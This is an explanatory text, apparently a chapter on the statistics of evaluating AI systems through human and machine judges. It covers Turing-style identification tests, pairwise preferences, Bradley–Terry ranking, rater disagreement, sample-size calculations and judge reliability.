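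Viewing time also has an upper limit of one second. If raters cannot tell a generator's images from real photographs at any viewing time, the staircase should climb to that limit and stay there. This should have happened with StyleGAN's faces, because raters without a time limit took 62 per cent of them for real photographs, compared with 61 per cent of the real ones. Yet the staircase settled at 439 milliseconds for the timed raters. They were different people and had feedback on 450 images, so they may have learnt to see something that the others missed. The starting point of 500 milliseconds may also have affected their result. Either way, 439 milliseconds is not a reliable estimate of the time an ordinary viewer needs.

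Viewing times also cannot be compared across different kinds of picture. StyleGAN's faces, 1,024 pixels wide, needed 363 milliseconds, almost exactly as long as ProGAN's much smaller ones. But without a time limit, raters misjudged only 28 per cent of images when StyleGAN's faces were mixed with real ones, against 40 per cent when ProGAN's were. The timed version cost about 360 dollars per generator and the untimed one about 60 dollars, so Zhou and colleagues used only the untimed version when they moved on from faces to objects. They add that text would need much longer viewing times.

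### Ranking several candidates

Raters can also compare machines with one another, which lets them grade poor machines even if all of them would lose to a person. According to Nisky and colleagues, an earlier study of robotic partners compared every partner with every other, including the human. Three models and a person make six pairs, so this takes more trials than the Pure test, which needs only three pairs. Raters can make all these comparisons at once by ranking the models and the person.

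In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model could imitate a particular person. A volunteer gave them more than 72,000 private messages spanning about ten years. They built five imitations from the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Some were fine-tuned (trained further on the messages), some looked up relevant messages before answering, and some combined the two methods.

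The volunteer and the five imitations answered 60 questions, half everyday conversation and half about personal opinions. Raters saw the six replies in random order and ranked them by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. Seven raters had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and another five were strangers who had read a short profile.

The friends put the volunteer's real reply first more often than any imitation, and its lead over the best imitation was statistically significant. The strangers preferred one of the imitations to the real reply by a wide margin. That imitation was produced by looking up old messages, without any fine-tuning, a method that did badly with the friends. Unlike the friends, the strangers did not know how the volunteer wrote and could judge only whether a reply was plausible.

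One ranking of six replies contains 15 pairwise comparisons, so Guo and colleagues could also compare the imitations with one another. Among the friends, a fine-tuned model that also looked up old messages beat the same model without fine-tuning in 69 per cent of comparisons, and a model with fine-tuning alone in 61 per cent. Showing this through forced choices against the real reply would have taken many more trials.

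How often an imitation comes first does not by itself show how good it is, because the rate also depends on how many other replies there are and how convincing they are. If k replies are equally convincing, each has a 1/k chance of coming first, so a perfect imitation among six equals would come first in only 17 per cent of rankings. If the six were instead the real reply, one perfect imitation and four hopeless ones, the perfect imitation would come first in 50 per cent.

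Five imitations built from one model are likely to share habits, so the real reply may stand out, and raters may then pick it without recognising the person. Raters who prefer the shared style will instead split their first places among several imitations, so each will look worse than it would alone. Six replies also take longer to read than two, and tired raters may order the lower places carelessly.

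Adding candidates to a ranking does little to separate a person from machines that are almost as good. Under the bell-curve model from earlier, a person who leads five equally good machines by Δ = 0.2 would come first in about 21 per cent of rankings, compared with 17 per cent by chance. In a forced choice against one machine, which requires the rater to read only a third as many replies, the person would win 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

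### Ratings and degrees of confidence

With a rating scale, people can directly judge how human-like a partner is without comparing it to a second partner. Prasad and colleagues describe two experiments in which people shook hands with a robot that ended in a metal rod. Participants could not see the robot and heard barroom sounds through headphones. They rated each handshake from 1 (like a robot) to 10 (like a human).

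| Who or what controlled the robot | Blindfolded participants | Participants in a virtual bar |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| A program that adapted to the participant | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| A basic program | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The person scored only 6.8, and Prasad and colleagues suggest that the rod made every handshake feel artificial. As in the experiment with the motorised handle, a developer should aim for the person's score, not the top of the scale. The adaptive program closed 74 per cent of the gap between the basic program's score and the person's in one experiment, and 61 per cent in the other.

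Ratings have weaknesses that forced choices avoid. One rater's 7 may be another's 5, and the step from 3 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 8 to 9. People also tend to judge a partner against the others they have met, so a mediocre handshake may get a high rating after several terrible ones. Averaging can also hide disagreement. If half the raters give a 1 and half give a 10, the average is the same as if all of them were unsure. Studies of robot handshakes use five-, seven- and ten-point scales for qualities as different as naturalness and warmth, and Prasad and colleagues found the results hard to compare.

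Researchers can keep the choice between "human" and "machine" and also ask raters how confident they are. Suppose raters judge 100 conversations with people and 100 with a machine as follows.

| Answer | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Surely human | 40 | 20 |
| Probably human | 25 | 25 |
| Probably machine | 20 | 25 |
| Surely machine | 15 | 30 |

If we ignore the raters' degrees of confidence, they answered "human" for 65 per cent of the people's conversations and 45 per cent of the machine's. This gives one point on the ROC curve, and the area under straight lines through it is 0.60. The four answers give three points, because researchers can draw the line between human and machine below "surely human", below "probably human" or below "probably machine". The area rises to 0.64 because the two middle answers contain information that is lost in the simple verdict. An area of 0.64 corresponds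 to a win rate of about 36 per cent for the machine in a forced choice.

This works best when the same raters judge both people and machines, so that each rater's idea of "surely" applies to both. It still works if confident raters are often wrong, as many were about the artificial faces, because the area then falls below 0.5 and reveals the mistake. Results can mislead when researchers give confident answers extra weight because they assume those answers are more accurate.

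## Asking which is better: preference and rater disagreement

Many AI systems do not need to resemble people. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a contract wants a good summary, and does not mind if it is tidier than a lawyer's. Researchers who test such systems therefore ask raters which output is better.

The limit of 50 per cent does not apply to the resulting win rate, because a machine's work can be better than people's even though a machine cannot be more human than they are. When it is better, a careful rater may rightly pick it in 90 per cent of pairs.

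A score of 50 per cent also means something different when raters are asked which source is better. Raters may find the two sources equally good, one source may be better at half of the tasks and worse at the rest, or half of the raters may like a style that the other half dislike.

### Both questions about the same answers

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, paired real answers from the discussion platforms Zhihu, Quora and Reddit with language models' answers to the same questions. For each of 400 pairs, 100 university students said which answer looked more like a real user's and which one they would rather like or endorse.

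| How the researchers produced the AI answer | Pairs | AI answer seemed more human | Raters preferred the AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 134 | 6.7% | 60.4% |
| Request with a real answer as an example | 134 | 25.4% | 63.4% |
| Plain request, then a rewrite with less explanation | 132 | 31.1% | 67.4% |

The percentages are the share of pairs in which most of the 100 raters chose the AI answer, so a pair in which 51 raters chose it counts as much as a unanimous one. For the plain requests, the published figures imply that in 74 of the 134 pairs most raters thought the real answer was more human but preferred the AI's. The opposite happened in only two pairs.

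Rewriting the answers made them seem human much more often, but the rise in preference from 60 to 67 per cent could be due to chance. A developer who tracked only preference would hardly have noticed the change. Zhang and colleagues point out that raters answered both questions on the same page, so one answer may have influenced the other.

A preference win rate also depends on which people the machine is compared with. Beating the users of a discussion platform is weak evidence that a machine would beat experts. OpenAI's GDPval test therefore compares AI systems' work with that of professionals in the same occupation. But OpenAI does not publish a score for every model, and it gave none for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026).

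### From choices to a scale

Raters can also compare models with one another. Public sites such as Chatbot Arena show visitors answers from two unnamed models and ask them to vote for the better one. With dozens of models, there are too many pairs for a reader to take in, so researchers use the votes to place all the models on a single scale.

They usually do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a number called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

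win rate of A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where e is about 2.718. If A is ahead by 0.4, e^−0.4 is 0.67, and the win rate is 1/1.67, or 60 per cent.

| Gap in strength | Stronger system's win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Gaps add up along the scale. If A leads B by 0.4 and B leads C by 0.4, then A leads C by 0.8 and should win 69 per cent of their comparisons, even if no rater has compared the two. A computer finds the strengths by searching for the values that make the raters' choices most probable. Elo ratings, also used in chess, follow the same formula in smaller units, so a gap of 0.4 is about 70 Elo points.

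The model gives nearly the same win rates as the bell-curve model from earlier sections once the units are converted. Both assume that a single number per system is enough to predict every comparison.

### Why choices give order but not level

The formula contains only the difference between two strengths. If every system's strength rises by 1, the differences and win rates stay the same. A year of arena rankings therefore can't show whether the models all became much better or did not change at all. Nor can the rankings show how good the answers are at a given moment, because the winner of a comparison may be the better of two excellent answers or of two useless ones.

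Researchers can solve part of this problem by keeping one competitor unchanged, such as an old model or a fixed set of human answers. Suppose an old model is as strong as its rivals, and then all the rivals improve by 1. Their win rates against it rise from 50 to 73 per cent, which reveals the progress. But if the rivals keep improving, they will eventually win almost every comparison with the old model, and researchers will need a stronger one.

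Ratings measure how good something is more directly than pairwise comparisons do. A rater who gives a painting 2 out of 5 is saying that it is poor, not just that another painting is better.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected ratings and choices from the same people. Fifteen specialists judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. They first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared paintings in pairs on the same qualities and could declare a tie.

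The experts agreed more when they chose between paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. Zhao and colleagues also converted the ratings into choices by treating the painting with the higher score as the one chosen. All five experts agreed on 29 per cent of these converted choices, compared with 42 per cent when they chose directly. This may be partly because the experts used the scale differently. The share of an expert's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10 to 81 per cent.

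This does not show that choices are the better use of an expert's time. Each expert made 3,060 choices but gave only 250 ratings, so the choices took about 108 hours in total and the ratings about 7. The experts also knew the paintings better when they compared them, because they had always rated them first.

The researchers combined the two kinds of judgement. They used choices to rank the paintings, and set the level of the scores with a few reference paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on. To check the result, they calculated the final scores twice, once with a method based on Elo ratings and once with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. The two sets differed by an average of 0.16 points on the 1-to-5 scale. Without the reference paintings, the difference rose to 0.28 points.

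### How disagreement limits prediction

Many developers train programs to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Disagreement among people limits how accurate such a program can be. If 90 per cent of raters prefer A to B, the best prediction is A, which will be right for 90 per cent of them. If only 60 per cent prefer A, the best prediction is still A, but it will be right for only 60 per cent.

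Suppose that half of all pairs split raters 90/10 and the other half split them 60/40. The highest possible accuracy is then

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75.

No program can beat 75 per cent on average, however well it understands quality, unless it knows something about the individual rater.

Suppose raters split 90/10 on half the pairs and 60/40 on the other half. Two raters agree on a 90/10 pair if both choose A or both choose B, so the probability that they agree is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For a 60/40 pair it is 0.52, which makes the average 67 per cent. A program that predicts a rater's choice correctly 72 per cent of the time would therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another. It would not necessarily be a better judge of quality, because it could reach that figure just by learning what the majority prefers.

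### Checking a ceiling from five designers

Researchers have to estimate this ceiling from a limited number of raters and can easily overestimate it. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared posters, logos and other designs by four image generators. They worked in two groups of five and judged nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony, with 80 design briefs for each criterion. The four designs for each brief make six pairs, so the dataset has 4,320 pairs with five votes each.

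Zhu and colleagues give two ceilings, 0.741 and 0.767. They call the first a "leave-one-out" figure, meaning how often a single designer agrees with the majority of the other four. But their formula includes each designer's own vote when determining the majority. It divides the larger number of votes by five, so a 3–2 split gives 0.6.

Leaving that vote out gives a different answer. If we remove one of the three designers on the winning side, the remaining votes are tied 2–2, so the designer matches the result of a coin toss half of the time. If we remove one of the two on the losing side, the others are 3–1 against that designer. The correct value for a 3–2 split is therefore

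3/5 × 0.5 + 2/5 × 0 = 0.3.

| Split of the votes | Share of pairs | Published formula | Own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.741 | 0.602 |

A panel of five people who toss coins makes the problem obvious. They would split 5–0 on 6 per cent of pairs, 4–1 on 31 per cent and 3–2 on 63 per cent. The published formula would give them 0.69, although nobody can predict a coin toss more than half of the time. With the rater's own vote left out, the figure is exactly 0.5. (The paper's own table gives 0.625 for random raters, but this is the share of 3–2 splits, not the average that the formula produces.)

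The second ceiling, 0.767, assumes that a program gets every 5–0 and 4–1 pair right and guesses on the rest. It has a similar problem, because some of the clear majorities will occur by chance. This method also gives 0.69 for the people with coins.

A better estimate comes from how often two designers agree. The published splits imply that any two designers in a group agreed on 57.6 per cent of pairs on average. If p is the share of all designers who prefer one design to the other, two of them agree with probability

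p² + (1 − p)² = 0.5 + 2(p − 0.5)².

Setting this to 0.576 gives a p of about 0.695. That is the ceiling if every pair divides designers to the same degree, and it is lower if some pairs divide them more than others. So if these designers are typical, no program could correctly predict a new designer's choices more than about 70 per cent of the time without knowing that designer's taste.

The correction makes the researchers' program look better. They trained it on the designers' choices, and it matched the majority in 61.1 per cent of new pairs. That is about as well as a single designer does on the corrected figure of 60 per cent, although the researchers conclude that the program is 13 points worse. The comparison is rough because the program had to match a majority of five designers instead of four. The program also has room to improve, as it was right about only 65 per cent of the pairs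 on which all five designers agreed.

### Why similar systems end up near 50 per cent

Raters disagree most when systems are about equally good. In the Bradley–Terry model, a system that leads by 2 in log-odds wins 88 per cent of choices, while a system that leads by 0.2, a common gap between modern systems, wins only 55 per cent.

Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, asked 24 people which of two pictures had the more realistic texture, for example in fur or leaves. This question lies between identification and preference. The pictures came from eight image generators and two sets of real photographs, and raters could call a tie. In 4,800 comparisons, both sets of photographs scored well above 50 per cent. All eight generators scored close to or below 50 per cent, and their margins of error overlapped.

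Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Each comparison gives one source a win and another a loss, so the average score is 50 per cent if every source appears equally often. If both sets of photographs won 80 per cent of their comparisons, the eight generators would have to average 42.5 per cent, however good they were.

Close scores can still give a reliable order. Xu and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two groups of 12 and ranked the generators and one set of photographs separately for each group. The correlation between the two rankings was typically 0.92. A few direct comparisons between generators were also fairly clear. For example, raters chose DiT over StyleGAN-XL 42 times and StyleGAN-XL over DiT 16 times, with 44 ties.

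Such a result depends heavily on how ties are counted. DiT's win rate is 72 per cent if ties are excluded, 63 per cent if a tie counts as half a win, and 84 per cent if it counts as a full win. Counting ties as full wins also gives StyleGAN-XL 59 per cent, so each generator appears to beat the other. Researchers who report "wins or ties" should therefore not treat 50 per cent as the point of equality.

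Close comparisons may also measure something other than the intended quality. The raters were supposed to judge only the texture, but several said that when both pictures looked clearly fake, they relied on their impression of the content.

Raters also often disagree about long texts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked reports by six AI research systems on computer science questions. Two experts judged each of 600 pairs, and they gave the same verdict in only 55 per cent, counting a tie as a possible verdict. Agreement was much higher when the researchers looked only at three systems of clearly different quality. Including a bad system can therefore be enough to raise the agreement a study reports.

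How ties are scored also affects agreement. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises from 55 to 82.9 per cent if a pair earns half credit when only one expert calls a tie. This cannot be right, because half credit for all of the remaining 45 per cent would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5.

### Is disagreement error or taste?

A 60/40 split in favour of A can have two different causes. Every rater may slightly prefer A but choose B 40 per cent of the time out of haste or uncertainty. Or 60 per cent of the raters may always prefer A, while the rest always prefer B.

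If raters disagree because some make mistakes, researchers can collect more votes until the better answer becomes clear. But if their tastes differ, more votes only measure the size of each group more precisely, and a developer who follows a 60 per cent majority will disappoint the other 40 per cent of users. The cause of disagreement also affects how accurately a program can predict raters' choices. Careless mistakes are unpredictable, but if raters differ only in taste, a program given each rater's taste could in principle predict every choice.

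Asking each person once cannot distinguish the two explanations, but asking them twice can help. Zhao and colleagues showed each expert 30 pairs of paintings twice, and the experts repeated their verdict between 78 and 93 per cent of the time. The published figures imply that two different experts agreed on between 63 and 70 per cent of pairs. The experts contradicted themselves, so they made some errors, but they disagreed with one another more than errors alone would explain. Some may have remembered their first verdict, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

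Hwang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the experts' different ideas of what makes a good answer. They also asked the experts to judge particular qualities of each report, and compared these judgements with the experts' overall preferences. One expert mostly preferred reports that were relevant and complete, while another cared more about whether the citations supported the claims. Their explanation is plausible, but each expert judged at most 30 pairs in this part of the study, so some of the apparent differences may be due to chance.

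Zhu and colleagues lean towards explaining the disagreement as error. They think their designers shared a weak common order of preference, with individual noise on top. Yet in one group, the pair that disagreed most included the same designer on all five criteria. In the other group, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on three of the four criteria. This pattern might reflect unusual taste, but a careless rater would also produce it.

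Whether to treat disagreement as error probably depends on what people are judging. The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study agreed most about whether a design showed the requested text correctly, which they could check against the brief. Two designers agreed on about 61 per cent of pairs when they judged this, but on only 55 per cent when they judged colour harmony. A rater who overlooks a spelling mistake is wrong, and the others can outvote them. It makes less sense to outvote a rater who dislikes orange, because that is a matter of taste.

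### When majority preferences run in a circle

Differences of taste can also leave a group with no best option. Suppose three raters rank three systems as follows.

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer system A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. In this pattern, which social scientists call a Condorcet cycle, each system beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other, even though each rater's own preferences are consistent.

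The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such a circle, because if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. Fitted to these votes, the model gives all three systems the same strength and predicts a win rate of 50 per cent for every pair, although the real win rates in each pair are 67 and 33 per cent.

In the TASTE dataset, the majority's preferences were circular for between 6 and 15 per cent of design briefs, depending on the criterion. Five designers ranking four designs at random would produce circular majority preferences for about 21 per cent of briefs. Zhu and colleagues argue that the low rates rule out groups of designers with opposing tastes. But for five of the nine criteria, the difference from 21 per cent could be due to chance.

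Opposing groups also need not produce circles. If three designers rank the designs A, B, C, D and the other two rank them D, C, B, A, the three win every pairwise vote, so no circle appears. The rate of circles can therefore be low even when a large minority consistently wants the opposite.

Different tasks can have the same effect as different raters. The table could also describe three kinds of task, with A best at programming, B at poetry and C at translation. An overall ranking then depends on which other systems take part. Suppose a developer adds two near-copies of B to an arena, making three versions. A usually beats all three, so its average win rate rises to 58 per cent, while C usually loses to them and falls to 42 per cent. A now ranks well above C, even though raters who compare the two directly still prefer C in two cases out of three.

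## How many judgements and raters a comparison needs

A single choice carries little information because a rater who finds one system slightly better gives the same answer as one who finds it far better. Small differences therefore show up only over many choices. Researchers can calculate how many choices they need before they recruit anyone, but few have done so. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined 97 experiments from a 2019 language-processing conference in which people evaluated text. Only 24 per cent reported a significance test, and only one included a sample size calculation.

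### The arithmetic of one-bit answers

If researchers collect n independent judgements comparing two equally good systems, the win rate will vary around 50 per cent from study to study. Its standard error (the typical size of this variation) is 0.5/√n. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme in fewer than 5 per cent of studies, which means the win rate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50 per cent.

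Researchers usually also want 80 per cent power, which means that a real difference should give a significant result in four studies out of five. For this, the true rate has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. If the true rate differs from one half by δ, then

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, so n = (1.4/δ)².

| True win rate | Difference between the sources (Δ) | Independent judgements needed |
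|---|---|---|
| 60% (or 40%) | 0.36 | 196 |
| 55% (or 45%) | 0.18 | 784 |
| 52% (or 48%) | 0.07 | 4,900 |

Halving a win rate's distance from 50 per cent quadruples the number of judgements needed to detect it. Typical studies are too small to detect the narrow differences between modern systems. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), the median human evaluation of machine-written text used 100 texts. With one judgement per text, such a study can reliably detect only a win rate of 64 per cent or more.

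A yes/no design needs about twice as many judgements as a forced choice to detect the same small Δ, because researchers have to estimate both the machine's score and the human reference rate. For a Δ of 0.18, it needs about 1,550 judgements, half of them on real people. But each judgement covers one behaviour instead of two, so raters look at about as much material in total.

### Comparing ten systems

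Ten systems make 45 pairs, so detecting a 55 per cent win rate in every pair takes 45 × 784 judgements, or about 35,000. More are needed, because 45 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about two false positives if all the systems were equal. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can run every pairwise comparison and correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by 45, which raises the requirement to about 1,700 judgements per pair and 76,000 in total.

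The Bradley–Terry model from the previous section can reduce the number of judgements needed. If each system has a single strength, then comparing A with C and B with C also provides evidence about how A compares with B. With ten nearly equal systems and equal numbers of judgements for every pair, the model needs only a fifth as many judgements, or about 7,000 before any correction. This reduction is valid only if one number per system describes the raters' choices well, and circular preferences violate that assumption.

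Researchers need even fewer judgements if they want only a good overall ranking. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) compared 24 systems that turn recordings into written music, which make 276 pairs. In simulations, 80 participants making 30 comparisons each were enough for the target 90 per cent chance of recovering the ranking. The final study had 106 participants and 3,180 judgements, or fewer than 12 per pair. Testing every pair for a 55 per cent win rate would have taken about 216,000 judgements.

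### Showing that there is no difference

Showing that a machine is indistinguishable from people is harder than finding a difference, because no finite study can show that the true win rate is exactly 50 per cent. A study can show that the rate is close to 50 per cent if the researchers say in advance how close is close enough.

Suppose they choose 5 points. They then need to rule out a rate below 45 per cent and a rate above 55 per cent, using a separate 5 per cent test for each. Both tests have to succeed, so each needs 90 per cent power for the pair to have 80 per cent:

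n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 860.

This figure assumes that the true rate is exactly 50 per cent. If the true rate is 52 per cent, it is only 3 points below the upper limit, and the study needs about 1,700 judgements.

Many studies instead run an ordinary significance test and treat a non-significant result as a pass. The Finnish Turing test in *Cultural Competence in Context* did this with 36 final verdicts. Its score of 0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1, gave a p-value of 0.865. If the raters had been guessing, a result at least this far from zero would have occurred in 86.5 per cent of studies. This does not mean the machine has an 86.5 per cent chance of being indistinguishable from people.

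The published figures give a plausible range of about −0.30 to 0.36 for the true score, which corresponds to a rater accuracy of 35 to 68 per cent if an undecided verdict counts as half right. With 36 verdicts, the study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting an accuracy of 60 per cent, so a machine that raters recognised 60 per cent of the time would usually have passed. A machine passes more easily under this rule when the study is smaller.

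Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a null result is hard to confirm, and included ELIZA partly for that reason. Even so, they describe GPT-4.5 without its persona as indistinguishable from humans among online participants, where it won 32 of 76 games (42 per cent). Its true win rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 31 to 53 per cent. A study with 76 games can reliably detect a machine's disadvantage only if the machine's true win rate is about 34 per cent or lower.

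### When one rater gives many answers

All these figures assume independent judgements. Two answers from the same rater are usually more alike than two answers from different raters, because a person who takes typing errors as a sign of a machine will do so every time. If each rater gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number = total number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

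With 20 answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The study would then need about 2,270 judgements in place of 784 independent ones, which would take 114 raters. Each additional answer from the same rater adds less information. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of answers from one rater is worth only ten independent judgements, so the study needs at least 79 raters.

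In the Finnish data, the raters also gave a verdict after each question, about five each on average. If each rater's verdicts had been independent, the raters' average scores would have had a standard deviation of about 0.42. It was actually 0.53, so the variance was about 1.6 times as large. Each rater kept the same human partner throughout, which probably added to the correlation between a rater's verdicts.

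Answers can also be correlated because they concern the same item. If 50 raters all read the same ten conversations, one unusually stiff human partner will affect 50 judgements. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of related observations. Miller's examples are question-answering tests for language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Treating the questions as independent would have overestimated the effective sample size by a factor of about nine.

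Correlation can help when two systems face the same items. If both systems find the same questions hard, researchers can compare them question by question and remove much of the variation. When the systems' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference, and so halves the number of questions needed. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but its own figures lead to one half.)

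### Why more items cannot replace more raters

Raters differ in general skill and severity, and one may also like a particular system much more than other raters do. Statisticians call this last difference a system-by-rater interaction, and it limits what researchers can learn from a few raters.

Suppose every rater scores every system once on the same set of items. The reliability of the average scores, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the systems, is

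reliability = S / (S + I/nᵢ + R/nᵣ + E/(nᵢ × nᵣ)),

where nᵢ is the number of items and nᵣ the number of raters. S is the variance between systems. I measures how much the systems' relative performance changes from item to item, and R how much it changes from rater to rater. E covers everything else, including careless mistakes. A rater who gives every system low marks does not appear in the formula, because this severity affects all the systems equally.

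Adding items shrinks the I and E terms, but only adding raters shrinks the R term. With one rater, reliability approaches S/(S + R) as items are added. If S is 4 and R is 1, it can never exceed 0.8. The table uses these assumed values, plus 4 for I and 15 for E.

| Items | Raters | Judgements per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.80 |
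| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.96 |

Ten raters with ten items each do better than one rater with a thousand items, at a tenth of the number of judgements.

Real raters can be much less reliable than this. In the data used by *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated the fluency of 140 speech samples from language learners. The average of all 80 ratings had a reliability of 0.979, but a single rater's ratings had a reliability of only 0.371. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, it would take seven such raters to reach 0.8 and 16 to reach 0.9.

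### Measuring the limit with machine judges

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgements by language models. Nine models scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, and repeated each judgement three times. The questions came from three public benchmarks and a new set of questions that Anand selected because systems answered them differently.

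Six of the judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older one, and a second copy of a current judge accessed through a different provider. The table shows the highest reliability one judge could reach with unlimited questions, and how many judges would be needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three repeats.

| Questions | Ceiling, all nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed (nine / six) |
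|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |

A single judge always has a ceiling, but how high it is depends on which judges researchers consider acceptable and on the scoring instructions. Anand treats the result for the six current models as the main one, because nobody would choose the other three for a real evaluation. On matched material from MT-Bench, replacing a general scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

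Asking judges to choose between two answers instead of scoring them raised the ceiling much further. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed competitor on 24 questions, and saw each pair of answers in both orders. The ceiling for one judge was 0.986, with a plausible range from 0.934 to 1. The judges disagreed about how many points an answer deserved, but they almost always agreed about which systems usually gave the better answer.

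Even with a reliability of 0.986, one judge may be unable to separate similar systems. Anand's systems won between 10 and 87 per cent of their comparisons, and differences that large are easy to rank reliably. The same figures imply that one judge, even with unlimited questions, would find a significant difference between two systems only if their win rates differed by at least about 9 percentage points. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was smaller, at 7 points.

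### Errors that survive any number of raters

Anand's machine judges also favoured whichever answer came first. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, and for one system the gap was 25 points. If researchers always showed the same system first, it would win about 54 per cent of choices against an equally good competitor. More judgements would make the estimate more precise without removing the bias, and with about 1,000 the false advantage would probably be statistically significant.

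Researchers can easily remove this bias by showing each pair in both orders or randomising the order for every judgement. Biases about content are harder to remove. If every rater prefers longer answers, the raters agree, so the preference adds nothing to R in the reliability formula. It adds to S, because every rater gives higher scores to systems that write longer answers. On the public benchmarks in Anand's study, length explained between 13 and 17 per cent of the variance between systems.

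The Finnish test had a similar problem. Sixteen participants cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 verdicts, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. Adding more raters with the same belief would have made the result more precise, but it would still have measured how well the machine wrote colloquial Finnish.

High reliability can therefore hide a shared mistake. Anand tested this on summaries that experts had already scored. Moving from one machine judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and stopped improving well before the panel reached its full size. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, used language models to rate the politeness and suitability of learners' language, and also found that measures of agreement did not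 reveal a systematic bias.

### What carries over to human raters

The reliability formula applies to people as well as to machines, as does the advice to add raters before adding items and to balance the order of the answers. The numbers measured for machines do not apply to people. Anand's experiment does not show how strongly people favour the first of two answers, and people who see two conversations side by side may not favour either position.

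Anand compared machine judges with people on one dataset, in which three experts and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored summaries by 16 systems. The interaction R was 0.34 times S for the experts, 0.67 times S for the crowd workers, and between 0.07 and 0.13 times S for the machine judges. One expert could therefore reach a reliability of at most about 0.75, and one crowd worker at most about 0.60. The crowd workers' figure is very uncertain because their scores barely differed between systems. Anand warns that this single, dated task may make the machine judges look better than they are.

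The pairwise advantage probably exists for people too, since the experts on Chinese paintings in the previous section agreed more when they chose than when they rated, but its size is unknown. An advantage of human studies is that researchers can recruit hundreds of people, while there are only a few independent families of language models. With 200 raters, R has almost no effect in the formula, and the main problems become the cost and quality of the pool.

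### Recruiting and keeping a large pool

Conversations are expensive to judge. In the first online version of their three-party test, Jones and Bergen paid each participant $13.75 for about 50 minutes. Each participant acted as the rater in four games, so a judgement cost about $3.40 before the recruitment site's fees. At that price, detecting a 55 per cent win rate costs about $2,700 for one pair of sources and about $121,000 for 45 pairs. This expense is one reason researchers look for programs that can replace raters.

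Studies also lose participants before the final analysis. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, 870 people passed the first attention check and 616 remained in the final analysis, a loss of 29 per cent. The researchers attribute this mostly to technical difficulties. Drop-out did not differ significantly between the experimental conditions, but the p-value was 0.064, so this is weak evidence that the losses were random.

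Live games with several players lose more data, because one departure can end the game for everyone. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), 678 dropped out because they ran out of time, failed the quiz on the rules or chose to leave. Another 149 could not finish because a member of their group had left. In the Finnish test, 66 people registered and 36 completed the experiment. Researchers can recruit replacements, but the sample will still be biased if patient people are both more likely to stay and better at spotting machines.

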